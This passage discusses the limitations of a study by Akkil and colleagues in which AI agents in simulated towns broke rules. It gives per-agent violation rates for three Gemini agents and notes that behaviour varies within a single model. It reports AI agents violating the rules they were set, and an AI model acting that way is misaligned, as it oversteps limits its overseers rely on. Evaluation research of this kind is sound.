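Akkil and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models. They chose cheap models instead of each developer's best, and their figures come from one run per town, though other runs had broadly similar outcomes. They argue that violations followed the model and not the assigned role, but agents on the same model varied a lot even within one run. Of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town, Flora broke the rules in 7.8 percent of its actions, Mira in 3.1 percent and Anchor in 0.6 percent. Someone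 who had watched only Anchor would have thought Gemini 3 Flash fairly peaceful, and the Village usually has only one agent per model.
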